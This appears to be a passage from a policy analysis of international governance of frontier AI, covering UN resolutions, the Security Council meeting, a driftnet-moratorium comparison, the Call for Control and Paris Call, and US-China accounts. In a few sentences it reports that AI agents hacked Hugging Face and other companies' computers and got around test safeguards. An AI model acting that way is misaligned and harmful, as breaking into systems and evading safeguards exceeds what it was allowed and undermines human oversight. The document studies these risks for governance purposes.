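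In one paragraph the Assembly went further and called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that nobody can operate in line with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. This could rule out some systems, but each government decides for itself which ones. It also covers only use, so a lab could train such a system without going against the text. The Assembly also encouraged testing before deployment. Its long list of suggested measures comes closest to mentioning frontier AI in a clause on sharing information, which refers in passing to "advanced artificial intelligence systems".

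China led the second text, resolution 78/311, which had more than 140 co-sponsors when it passed without a vote on 1 July 2024, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), was meant to help developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and technology to build and use AI. In it, governments also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". They named no offender, but China had an obvious interest in that wording because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

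World leaders adopted the third text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, in September 2024. Its first objective is to close digital divides, and its fifth is to improve the governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reproduces the passages on AI in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. Their four aims are to assess where AI is heading, make national approaches compatible, build capacity, and promote transparency and "robust human oversight". Governments also invited companies to endorse the Compact and asked the secretary-general to publish the endorsements, so a lab can accept the text in its own name, which is unusual for a UN document.

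In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the annual discussion among governments that the Compact had promised. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out their rules.

| Text | Common purpose | Frontier AI | Military AI | Role for labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265 (March 2024) | Trustworthy AI for development | A passing reference to "advanced" systems | Outside its scope | An invitation to help develop rules |
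| 78/311 (July 2024) | AI capacity for developing countries | No separate treatment | Outside its scope | Encouragement to cooperate and invest |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | AI governance that benefits humanity | No separate treatment | Outside its scope | An invitation to endorse it |
| 79/325 (August 2025) | Shared science and discussion | No separate treatment | Outside its scope | A place in the discussion |

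Negotiators tightened the military exclusion while drafting 79/325, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). In an earlier draft, they only recalled that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. In the final text, they applied that limit directly to the work of both new bodies. The exclusion makes agreement easier, but it leaves a large gap when the same model can serve a hospital and an army.

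The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 therefore added little to what the Assembly had already said about sharing AI's benefits. None of these four UN texts is mainly about preventing a catastrophe, which was the original subject of the Bletchley summit.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they must publish a summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The UN General Assembly wanted the summary to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the scientists can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

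On 21 September 2026, before its annual report, the Panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). That summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a separate call for human control of AI, also on 21 September.

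Labs disagree about risk, and this leads the confident ones to race whatever the others do. A trusted panel could make restraint easier by narrowing that disagreement. But the Assembly asked the Panel to analyse existing research and gave it no right to inspect unreleased models, so it will often learn about the most worrying systems late.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in 2026, alongside the UN's AI for Good summit, and the second for New York in 2027. Two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, but only the 2027 pair has to seek governments' agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for international governance.

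Those understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. Governments therefore gave themselves about three years after the Compact to agree on which subjects matter most.

### The lab heads at the Security Council

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The lab heads who spoke asked for much more than the Assembly had offered. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman as saying that "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both wanted governments to set safeguards and prevent one company or country from holding the power of AI.

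Amodei made the most specific requests. He asked world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control.

Responding for the United States, Kratsios said worries about control did not justify pausing AI development or creating new global bodies to limit it. The day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against cliques that force others to take sides, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models.

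The two governments objected to different things. The American objection applies to almost any global rule. Fu's complaint about blocs and exclusion is compatible with a rule made by all countries, though probably not with one that restricts the publication of model weights.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the Council could not ignore the lab heads "because they are right". He promised Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. The United States could veto a binding decision by the Council, and Miliband's choice of the G20, which cannot bind its members, suggests that he did not expect such a decision.

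### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

Two months later, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, and regional pools of shared AI chips to give every country some computing power.

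The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity on 23 November 2026. Despite the title, the request Xinhua reports is for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in developing AI capacity in the Global South. This makes sense for countries that have no labs to regulate. Without experts or computers of their own, they may also be less able to test a dangerous model or respond to an attack.

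On the closing day, Guterres separately called on states to develop within a year "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). States could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

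The Secretary-General was more specific at the Security Council the next day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying their risks. He said governments should hold AI companies to account as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines. He also raised the military uses that the Assembly's four texts leave out, and again called for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

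This comes closer than anything in those texts to a purpose labs could act on, but it has only the secretary-general's authority behind it. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and states had not yet chosen a successor when he spoke. His deadline is November 2027, two months after the start of the session in which the Assembly will review the Compact, so governments would have to finish a framework at about the time they had planned to be discussing priorities. In a report carried by The Express Tribune, the news agency AFP called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" given the rivalry between the United States and China.

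### The driftnet moratorium

The UN General Assembly once recommended a halt to driftnet fishing, a profitable industry, and the fishing mostly stopped. By 1991 about 1,000 ships were fishing the Pacific with driftnets, walls of nearly invisible mesh up to 30 miles long. Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Pressed to Ban Drift Nets* (1991) put Japan's share at 600 ships, with most of the rest from Taiwan and South Korea. The crews mainly wanted squid but caught whatever swam into the nets. In 1990 observers on 74 Japanese vessels, roughly a tenth of the country's squid driftnet fishery, counted 81,956 blue sharks, 30,464 seabirds and 1,758 dolphins in the nets.

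States first argued over the burden of proof. Jenkins (1993), in *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing*, describes two rival drafts from 1989. The United States and 17 other countries wanted a moratorium unless the fishing nations could show that they would prevent unacceptable damage. Japan wanted one only if scientific data confirmed the need. The Assembly compromised by recommending a moratorium from mid-1992, with exceptions, and asking for a review of the evidence before then.

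Two years later the observers' data had weakened Japan's case. On 20 December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/215, *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources*, without a vote. The Assembly called for a 50% cut in driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and a complete moratorium on the high seas by 31 December. It asked governments and organisations to report violations to the secretary-general.

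Compliance was high but incomplete. A 1994 report by the secretary-general found that some driftnet fishing continued, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2011), from the U.S. National Marine Fisheries Service, called the moratorium "generally successful" after 19 years. Patrols in the North Pacific reported 98 sightings of driftnet vessels in 2006, including repeat sightings of the same ship, but only two in 2011, both of stateless vessels. Campaigners still reported illegal driftnetting in the Mediterranean.

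### How much was due to American threats

The United States began applying pressure before the Assembly took up the subject. Under a 1987 law, any country that had not agreed by 29 June 1989 to allow observers on its driftnet ships risked an American embargo on its fish. Japan signed six days before the deadline. South Korea and Taiwan missed it, but the president imposed no sanctions and both signed later. The evidence that undermined driftnetting therefore came from observers whom these governments had accepted under threat of sanctions.

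In August 1991 the US Senate voted to ban imports of marine products from countries that kept using driftnets, and Taiwan announced a phase-out the same month. A UN General Assembly committee record shows that Japan was still resisting on 11 October, when it circulated its own draft. Japan gave way in late November, almost a month before the Assembly adopted the resolution, though its fishermen and squid processors expected to lose $770 million a year. South Korea held out a little longer because its old ships, an embassy official said, were fit only for hauling garbage.

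The US Congress then made the threat more automatic with the *High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act*, which became law in November 1992. Once American officials identified a country whose ships used large driftnets on the high seas, the government had to close US ports to those ships and open talks. If the talks failed within 90 days, the president had to ban imports of the country's fish. If the import ban also failed, the president could extend it to goods such as cars and televisions.

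This sequence fits Jenkins's conclusion that driftnetting would still have been flourishing in 1993 without pressure from its opponents. That pressure came not only from the United States but also from Greenpeace, which filmed animals dying in the nets, and from South Pacific countries, which closed their waters to driftnet ships by treaty.

Threats alone do not explain the result, however. Miyaoka (2016), in *State-Society Relations Under Foreign Pressure*, compares driftnet fishing with whaling. Japan agreed in 1984 to stop commercial whaling, largely because of American economic threats. But in 1987 it began killing about 300 minke whales a year for research and selling the meat, and it continued despite constant criticism. Unlike the 1991 driftnet resolution, the whaling rules allowed an exception for research.

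The resolution probably did three things better than threats against one country at a time would have. It removed the exceptions in the 1989 text. It gave all the fleets one date, so Japanese owners had less reason to fear losing their squid to Taiwanese or Korean ships. And it let the United States present its sanctions as support for a rule that no state had voted against. American pressure seems to have been the main reason Japan agreed, while the resolution applied the agreement to all the fleets and made it easier to enforce.

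The legal scholar Dinah Shelton gives further reasons for caution in applying the case to AI (*Commitment and Compliance*, in de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons 1999). Her project compared non-binding texts in four fields and found that states complied better when an obligation was specific and meant refraining from something. A halt to one kind of AI training could meet both conditions. But she also found that rules work less well inside countries, where AI labs operate, than in shared areas such as the high seas, and less well for private actors, such as the labs, than for states.

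The greatest difference is the position of the United States. In 1991 it sponsored the resolution, and it had salmon fishermen to protect and a market that Japan needed. Now it has most of the frontier AI labs, and its government opposes global rules on AI. Aguirre wants every country to shut out AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, which is the nearest equivalent to the fish embargo. But Americans could buy squid caught another way, whereas a country that excludes the best AI models may find no good substitute.

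### Universality and its price

Most countries will live with the effects of frontier AI without a say in how labs build it. Guterres complained to the Security Council about this concentration of power. In the General Assembly, though, Barbados has the same vote as the United States, which is fair and may also be useful. McAdams and Nadler mention perceived legitimacy as one reason people treat a law as a focal point, and a text from all 193 members has a better claim to legitimacy than one from a few rich countries.

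The UN also keeps track of what it has asked for. In the United Nations' *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing, unauthorized fishing in zones of national jurisdiction* (2000), the secretary-general was still reporting on the driftnet moratorium nearly nine years after the resolution. The AI summits had no official to keep reporting on their work on risk thresholds.

Critics can fairly call the UN slow. After the Compact, governments took eleven months just to settle the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly can set a short deadline, as it did in 1991 when it gave driftnet fleets only a year to stop. But it had first taken up the subject in 1989, and AI models change far more in two years than driftnets did.

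American opposition leaves the other members of the General Assembly with an awkward choice. They could outvote the United States and recommend strict limits on frontier AI, but the country with the most frontier labs would then have publicly rejected those limits. If they keep looking for wording that the United States will let pass without a vote, they will probably get more texts about development. Equal voting also favors such texts, because far more members need access to AI than have a lab to restrain.

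The UN also has no direct authority over companies. The General Assembly "invites" and "encourages" them, and even the Security Council would have to work through the governments that regulate them. This matters less if those governments are willing to act, but the US government told the Council not to make rules, even though the heads of two American labs asked for them.

### Acceptance and publicity

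Adoption without a vote makes UN texts look more widely accepted than they are. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 this way on 26 August 2025, while the Trump administration was in office. Four weeks later, Kratsios rejected centralised global control. The two positions were compatible because the panel created by the resolution may not prescribe anything. A lab would be wrong to infer from the American silence in August that Washington wanted restraint.

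Labs have accepted few obligations that they could violate. A company can endorse the Compact without accepting any limits on its models. Amodei and Altman went further and asked in person for international safeguards, but this did not commit either of them to follow rules that the Council had not yet written.

Publicity is a clearer strength. A General Assembly resolution has an official number and text, and every government has a seat in the room when it passes. The Security Council meeting was even better in one respect, because rival lab heads spoke about the danger in front of both the American and Chinese governments. But AsiaOne names no head of a Chinese lab among the speakers, and a public meeting also spreads bad news. Everyone present heard that two leading labs wanted common rules and that the United States refused. A lab that had hoped the UN would soon restrain its competitors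 had reason to think this less likely.

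## Issuing it through a coalition or a pair of rivals

Governments that cannot win over every country can still issue a text with those that are willing. In the autumn of 2026, coalitions published two fairly detailed statements on frontier AI, but the coalitions did not include the United States or China, the two governments with the most power over the labs. The American and Chinese presidents met twice that autumn and agreed on a few points, but their governments put very little in writing.

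### Who has to be in the group

In the earlier example with six labs, each lab needed at least a 2/3 chance that all five others would hold back. Suppose a text completely persuades four of those five, but the fifth refuses to sign and is only 50% likely to hold back. The chance that all five hold back is then 50%, so the sixth lab will race. Endorsements from a hundred more countries would not change that chance unless those countries have some influence over the lab that refused.

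A lab that hasn't joined matters less if it is far behind. If it needs two years to build what the leaders have agreed not to build, they can ignore it for a while. Who needs to join therefore depends on what the rule covers. A rule about training the most capable models might need only a handful of labs and two governments, but one about models that help people make biological weapons would soon need many more, because weaker labs will be able to build those too.

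Some countries without a leading lab have leverage over labs elsewhere. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling its chipmaking machines, and the European Union can keep a model off its market. A broad coalition also has a better claim to speak for the people who will live with the results, but each additional government involved in the drafting can ask for weaker wording.

Organisers can avoid part of this problem by leaving the list of signatories open. A few governments agree on a text, publish it and invite others to sign. Latecomers cannot dilute the wording, and each new signature may encourage the next. But a government that had no part in the drafting may not want to sign, especially if it considers itself a superpower.

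The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began with about two dozen countries and now includes every member of the UN. The biggest producers, the United States and the European Community, were among the first to sign. The treaty could not take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals had ratified it, and it restricted trade with those that stayed out. A small group could begin because more countries could join later, but these other features gave the group its influence, and neither of the two AI coalitions of 2026 had them.

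### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland led the first coalition. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met to discuss AI. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, is the first signatory, followed by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and its prime minister, Petteri Orpo. The other signatories are listed roughly alphabetically by country. Støre and Stubb also issued a joint appeal for international cooperation on AI that day.

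The leaders wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They mentioned recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real computers, and made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks.
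2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

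The list of 21 September has 22 names, two of them from Finland, and covers 20 countries and the European Commission. Aguirre's figure of 22 countries probably comes from counting the names. Besides Norway and Finland, the countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the next day the count was 21 countries and the Commission.

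Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement himself. France held its own meeting seven weeks later. Perhaps both governments preferred to issue their own texts, which is understandable but gives labs more texts to keep track of.

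This was a quick way to get a specific text from governments on five continents. The third request also revived capability thresholds, which governments had dropped from the summit declarations after Seoul. But the signatories mostly asked other people to act. No company signed, although the first request is addressed to companies. A lab can require its own staff to run a test, but only a law can bind the lab itself, and the leaders did not promise to pass one at home. The Dutch government did not offer to use its hold over chips, nor did the Commission offer to use its hold over market access. They could have made a conditional commitment, for example to require independent testing once a certain number of other large markets did.

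### The Paris Call

The second coalition included labs. On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Governments and labs signed the same text, whereas at Seoul they had signed separate ones. The Paris Call is separate from the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit.

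Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, with three commitments.

- Policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will concentrate on dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and share them in a public repository.
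- Everyone in the industry is responsible according to their role. Developers will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and build mechanisms to shut their models down. The shutdown mechanisms must also work during training and internal use.
- The participants will share information about serious incidents and early warning signs. Policymakers will give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for reporting dangers.

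Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral AI, and four civil society groups. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese lab Sakana AI and all the civil society groups. The Canadian government noted that the declaration was still open to endorsements and that it was updating the list, which accounts for the added countries. Neither government explains the missing names.

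The wording also differs. In the Dutch version and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agreed that results were urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification, perhaps because it comes from an earlier draft. The omission is small and the passage commits nobody to anything, but verification is one of the most disputed subjects in AI policy. A coalition with no secretariat should agree on which website has the official text.

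Fewer governments signed the Paris Call than the Call for Control, and Germany was among those that initially signed only the earlier text. But the Paris Call brought in three G7 members that had stayed out in September (France, Japan and the United Kingdom) and two of the leading American labs. The most serious American absences were the US government and Google. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting but that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. No Chinese lab was on the lists of 9 and 10 November. Britain's signature did not commit Google DeepMind, even though the company is based in London.

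### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which helped launch the Red Lines call, thinks the Paris Call is too weak, Stanciuc reports. The text supports this. It contains no deadlines, penalties or shared limit on the risks a model may pose, so a lab could sign it and keep training any model it liked. Developers agreed to outside evaluation only "where appropriate". They also agreed to meet official safety standards, but this requires little of them in countries that have few such standards.

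Macron argued that AI was advancing very quickly and already posed real risks to collective security, so governments and labs had to act together. He wrote that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone on independent public evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. "Everyone" was an overstatement, because Bessent's government had not signed. The declaration also argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

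A better argument for the Paris Call is that a few of its promises are specific enough that people could tell if they were broken. A lab either has a way to shut down a model in the middle of training or it doesn't, and lab employees would soon notice if governments failed to open a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A lab also loses little by keeping these promises when its competitors don't, so it can keep them even while the race continues. That may be why two leading labs signed.

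CeSIA's criticism is therefore right about restraint but a bit harsh about the rest. Limits on what labs may build would be far more valuable than shutdown mechanisms, but OpenAI, Anthropic or both would probably not have supported a text that included them. Neither company had signed the Red Lines call, which asked for enforced limits. Amodei has since asked Congress for binding rules, so Anthropic may now accept stricter limits in a law that covers its rivals than in a pledge that does not.

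### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first notable agreement between the United States and China on military AI. They issued no joint statement, but each government included the point in its own account of the meeting. The United States had already announced in 2022 that it would keep humans involved in such decisions, but China had made no comparable public promise, so the Americans learned more from the agreement than the Chinese did.

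During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) mentions separate statements from the two sides and describes the Chinese one as a single page that was "light on details".

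The Chinese and American accounts nearly match. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the US reach an eight-point consensus") lists the dialogue and the channel as its seventh point. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released late on the last evening of the visit, announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

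"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it. Earlier that day, Trump had posted only that Xi "seemed to like" the term, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The eight points contain no such agreement and use the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence throughout. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump") also has Trump using the ordinary word.

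Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as counting this among the main achievements of the trip. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the guardrails nor the agreement on military AI. It says that Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human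 control". This was Xi's proposal, and the only agreement the article reports is to draw up an action plan for relations in general.

The longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026), also omits the guardrails and the military rule. In this account, Trump names "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, while Xi still says "artificial intelligence". Chinese state media are apparently willing to report the term as Trump's, but have not adopted it.

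| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In American accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | "Super intelligence" as the shared name for AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific commitment on AI | Humans take part in major military decisions |

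Both governments confirmed the narrow agreement on nuclear weapons. The agreement on military decisions covers much more, but its details come from one American official in a television interview. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

### Why two accounts are weaker than one text

None of these meetings produced a joint text on AI. The two presidents presumably know what they said to each other, but the people who train models or operate weapons were not in the room and can only go by what the governments publish.

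Suppose a Chinese officer and an American officer both want to keep a human in charge of an AI system, as long as the other side does the same. The American can read Bessent's interview. The Chinese officer, relying on Xinhua, finds only Xi's remark about human control, which does not mention the armed forces. So the American cannot assume that the Chinese officer has heard of a rule, and has less reason to trust it. With a single text, both officers would read what each side had promised, and each would know that the other had seen it.

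Chinese officials can read American news, so if they never contradict Bessent, their silence is some evidence that he described the agreement correctly. But they might also stay silent to avoid embarrassing Trump shortly before another summit. A government can also deny an agreement later much more easily if it only stayed silent than if it signed.

Bessent's own words also leave the scope unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". If a drone chose its own targets in a battle that humans started, the first version would appear to require a human in each decision, while the last might allow the drone to carry on alone because a human launched the operation. An army that found autonomous drones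 useful would prefer the last version.

The new name for AI causes a similar problem. The Statement on Superintelligence, like many researchers, uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities. If the White House uses it for all AI, an "SI incident" could mean a serious failure of any AI system, but an engineer at an American lab could just as reasonably think the channel covers only machines more powerful than today's. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

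Separate accounts let each government speak to its own public in its own terms, and neither has to give way on a word like "super intelligence" before they can agree on anything else. This can work, as it did in Lima, if both accounts contain the same commitment. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the American and Chinese governments instead used a single document, stating their disagreements in separate passages and then setting out what they had in common. They could do the same for AI on one page.

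### A text without the powers, or the powers without a text

The two American labs that signed the Paris Call did so as companies, which is better than a declaration endorsed only by ministers. OpenAI and Anthropic can each expect the other to know about the shutdown promise. But the promise doesn't change what either expects from Google, Meta or a Chinese lab. If one of those absent companies decides the outcome of the race, the signatories are in the same position as the sixth lab in the example, with most of its competitors persuaded and one still doubtful.

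The Call for Control does worse on acceptance, because its signatories mainly represent countries where few of the leading labs operate. Both coalition texts do fairly well on publicity because anyone can read them. However, changes to the signatory lists make it harder to tell who has joined, and the two versions of the Paris Call differ by a word.

The American and Chinese governments can compel nearly all the labs that matter. A short rule that both accepted and enforced at home would do more than any coalition's declaration, even with no other signatories. So far they have not accepted a rule that requires any lab to hold back. Al Jazeera reported in September that both presidents had rejected calls from the American tech industry to slow AI down. In November, Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead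 as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. These restrictions are compatible with keeping humans in charge of weapons, but a government that hears about guardrails in the same week as new chip controls may well suspect that the guardrails are meant to protect its rival's lead.

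The incident channel is more promising because neither country has to fall behind to use it. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's did to other companies in July 2026, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if the two governments shared no other purpose. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

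Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. That is a fair reading of the plan. The AI dialogue was supposed to meet in November, but Xinhua did not report in its accounts of the Shenzhen summit whether it had.

On present evidence, the coalition has produced the more useful text, but the pair of rivals, the United States and China, has the more useful membership. A coalition text is the better choice for promises that labs can keep whatever their rivals do, such as shutdown mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers. A promise that would let a rival get ahead is unlikely to hold anyone back for long unless both the United States and China join, so it is worth accepting a much shorter and plainer text to include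 them.

The two routes can also help each other. The Paris signatories recognised the value of classifying AI incidents in the same way, but did not promise to do so. The American and Chinese governments also need a common classification for their channel. If the Paris group produced one, China might refuse to adopt a standard from a group it had not joined, particularly as its UN ambassador warned in September against exclusive blocs. But it could use the same categories without signing anything, and Bessent, who took part in the Paris meeting and worked on the channel, is well placed to suggest them.

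Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. There they could fix the weakest part of the Shenzhen agreement without any new concessions, by publishing the rule on military decisions with matching wording in both languages. If they cannot agree on the wording, it will be reasonable to doubt that they ever agreed on the rule.

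## Wording the text so that actors can act on it

Two of the five tests depend mostly on the wording. A text passes the exclusion test if it rules out something an actor would otherwise do, and the guidance test if it helps with a case the drafters never mentioned. Wording that passes either test tends to reduce the number of parties willing to sign, but some choices reduce it much more than others.

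### A purpose or a prohibition

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* give the example of a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". In the earlier example, a lab has a model train its successor with no human checking the work. If a manager approves the project and nobody looks at it again, the lab has explicit authorisation and has complied with the wording of the ban. A commitment to keep people able to understand and stop their systems would count against the project even with the manager's approval.

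But the lab could reply that it understands its systems well enough, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. The prohibition works better against a lab that never asked anyone for approval.

A drafter can include the reason for a ban in the ban itself. Another of the organisers' examples, the "termination principle", would forbid developing systems that people could not switch off immediately if they lost meaningful control of them. Even without an explicit rule about passwords, an engineer could infer from this that a model should not hold the only passwords to the machines it runs on.

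Calls for prohibitions attract fewer signatures because a potential signatory may want to do what would be prohibited. That is probably why the heads of the leading labs signed the extinction statement but neither of the later calls for prohibitions.

### A principle or a number

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) states that nobody should deploy superintelligence they cannot control, a principle almost any lab could accept. Each lab decides for itself whether it has control. The principle covers only deployment, so it does not limit what a lab can train.

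Stating a limit as a number leaves less to the lab's judgement. It also makes clear who has the most to lose by signing, because any limit on capability will be closer to one lab's current model than to another's, and the closest lab stands to lose the most.

Negotiators sometimes agree on a number before scientists can justify it. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments cited a "scientific view" that global warming should stay below 2°C. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) points out that scientists had not agreed on where the danger began. A year later, negotiators were discussing 1.5°C. The 2°C limit gave governments a common target, but they could all see that disaster would not strike at exactly that temperature.

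### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg first tested the effect of this uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups in their experiment usually cooperated to avoid a disaster if they knew where the threshold was, even when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

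*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) varied the size of the uncertainty. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, players in groups of ten each received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips, with ten available at €0.10 each and ten at €1.00 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

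| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| At exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 |
| Between 140 and 160 | None of 10 |
| Between 135 and 165 | None of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | None of 10 |

The payoffs explain most of this. A costly chip earns its buyer only €0.05 directly, so it is worth buying only if it makes the €15 loss sufficiently less likely. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip cuts the chance of the loss by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. The buyer therefore pays €1.00 for a benefit of €0.20, so a selfish player won't buy the chip, even though the ten players together would gain €2.00 from it.

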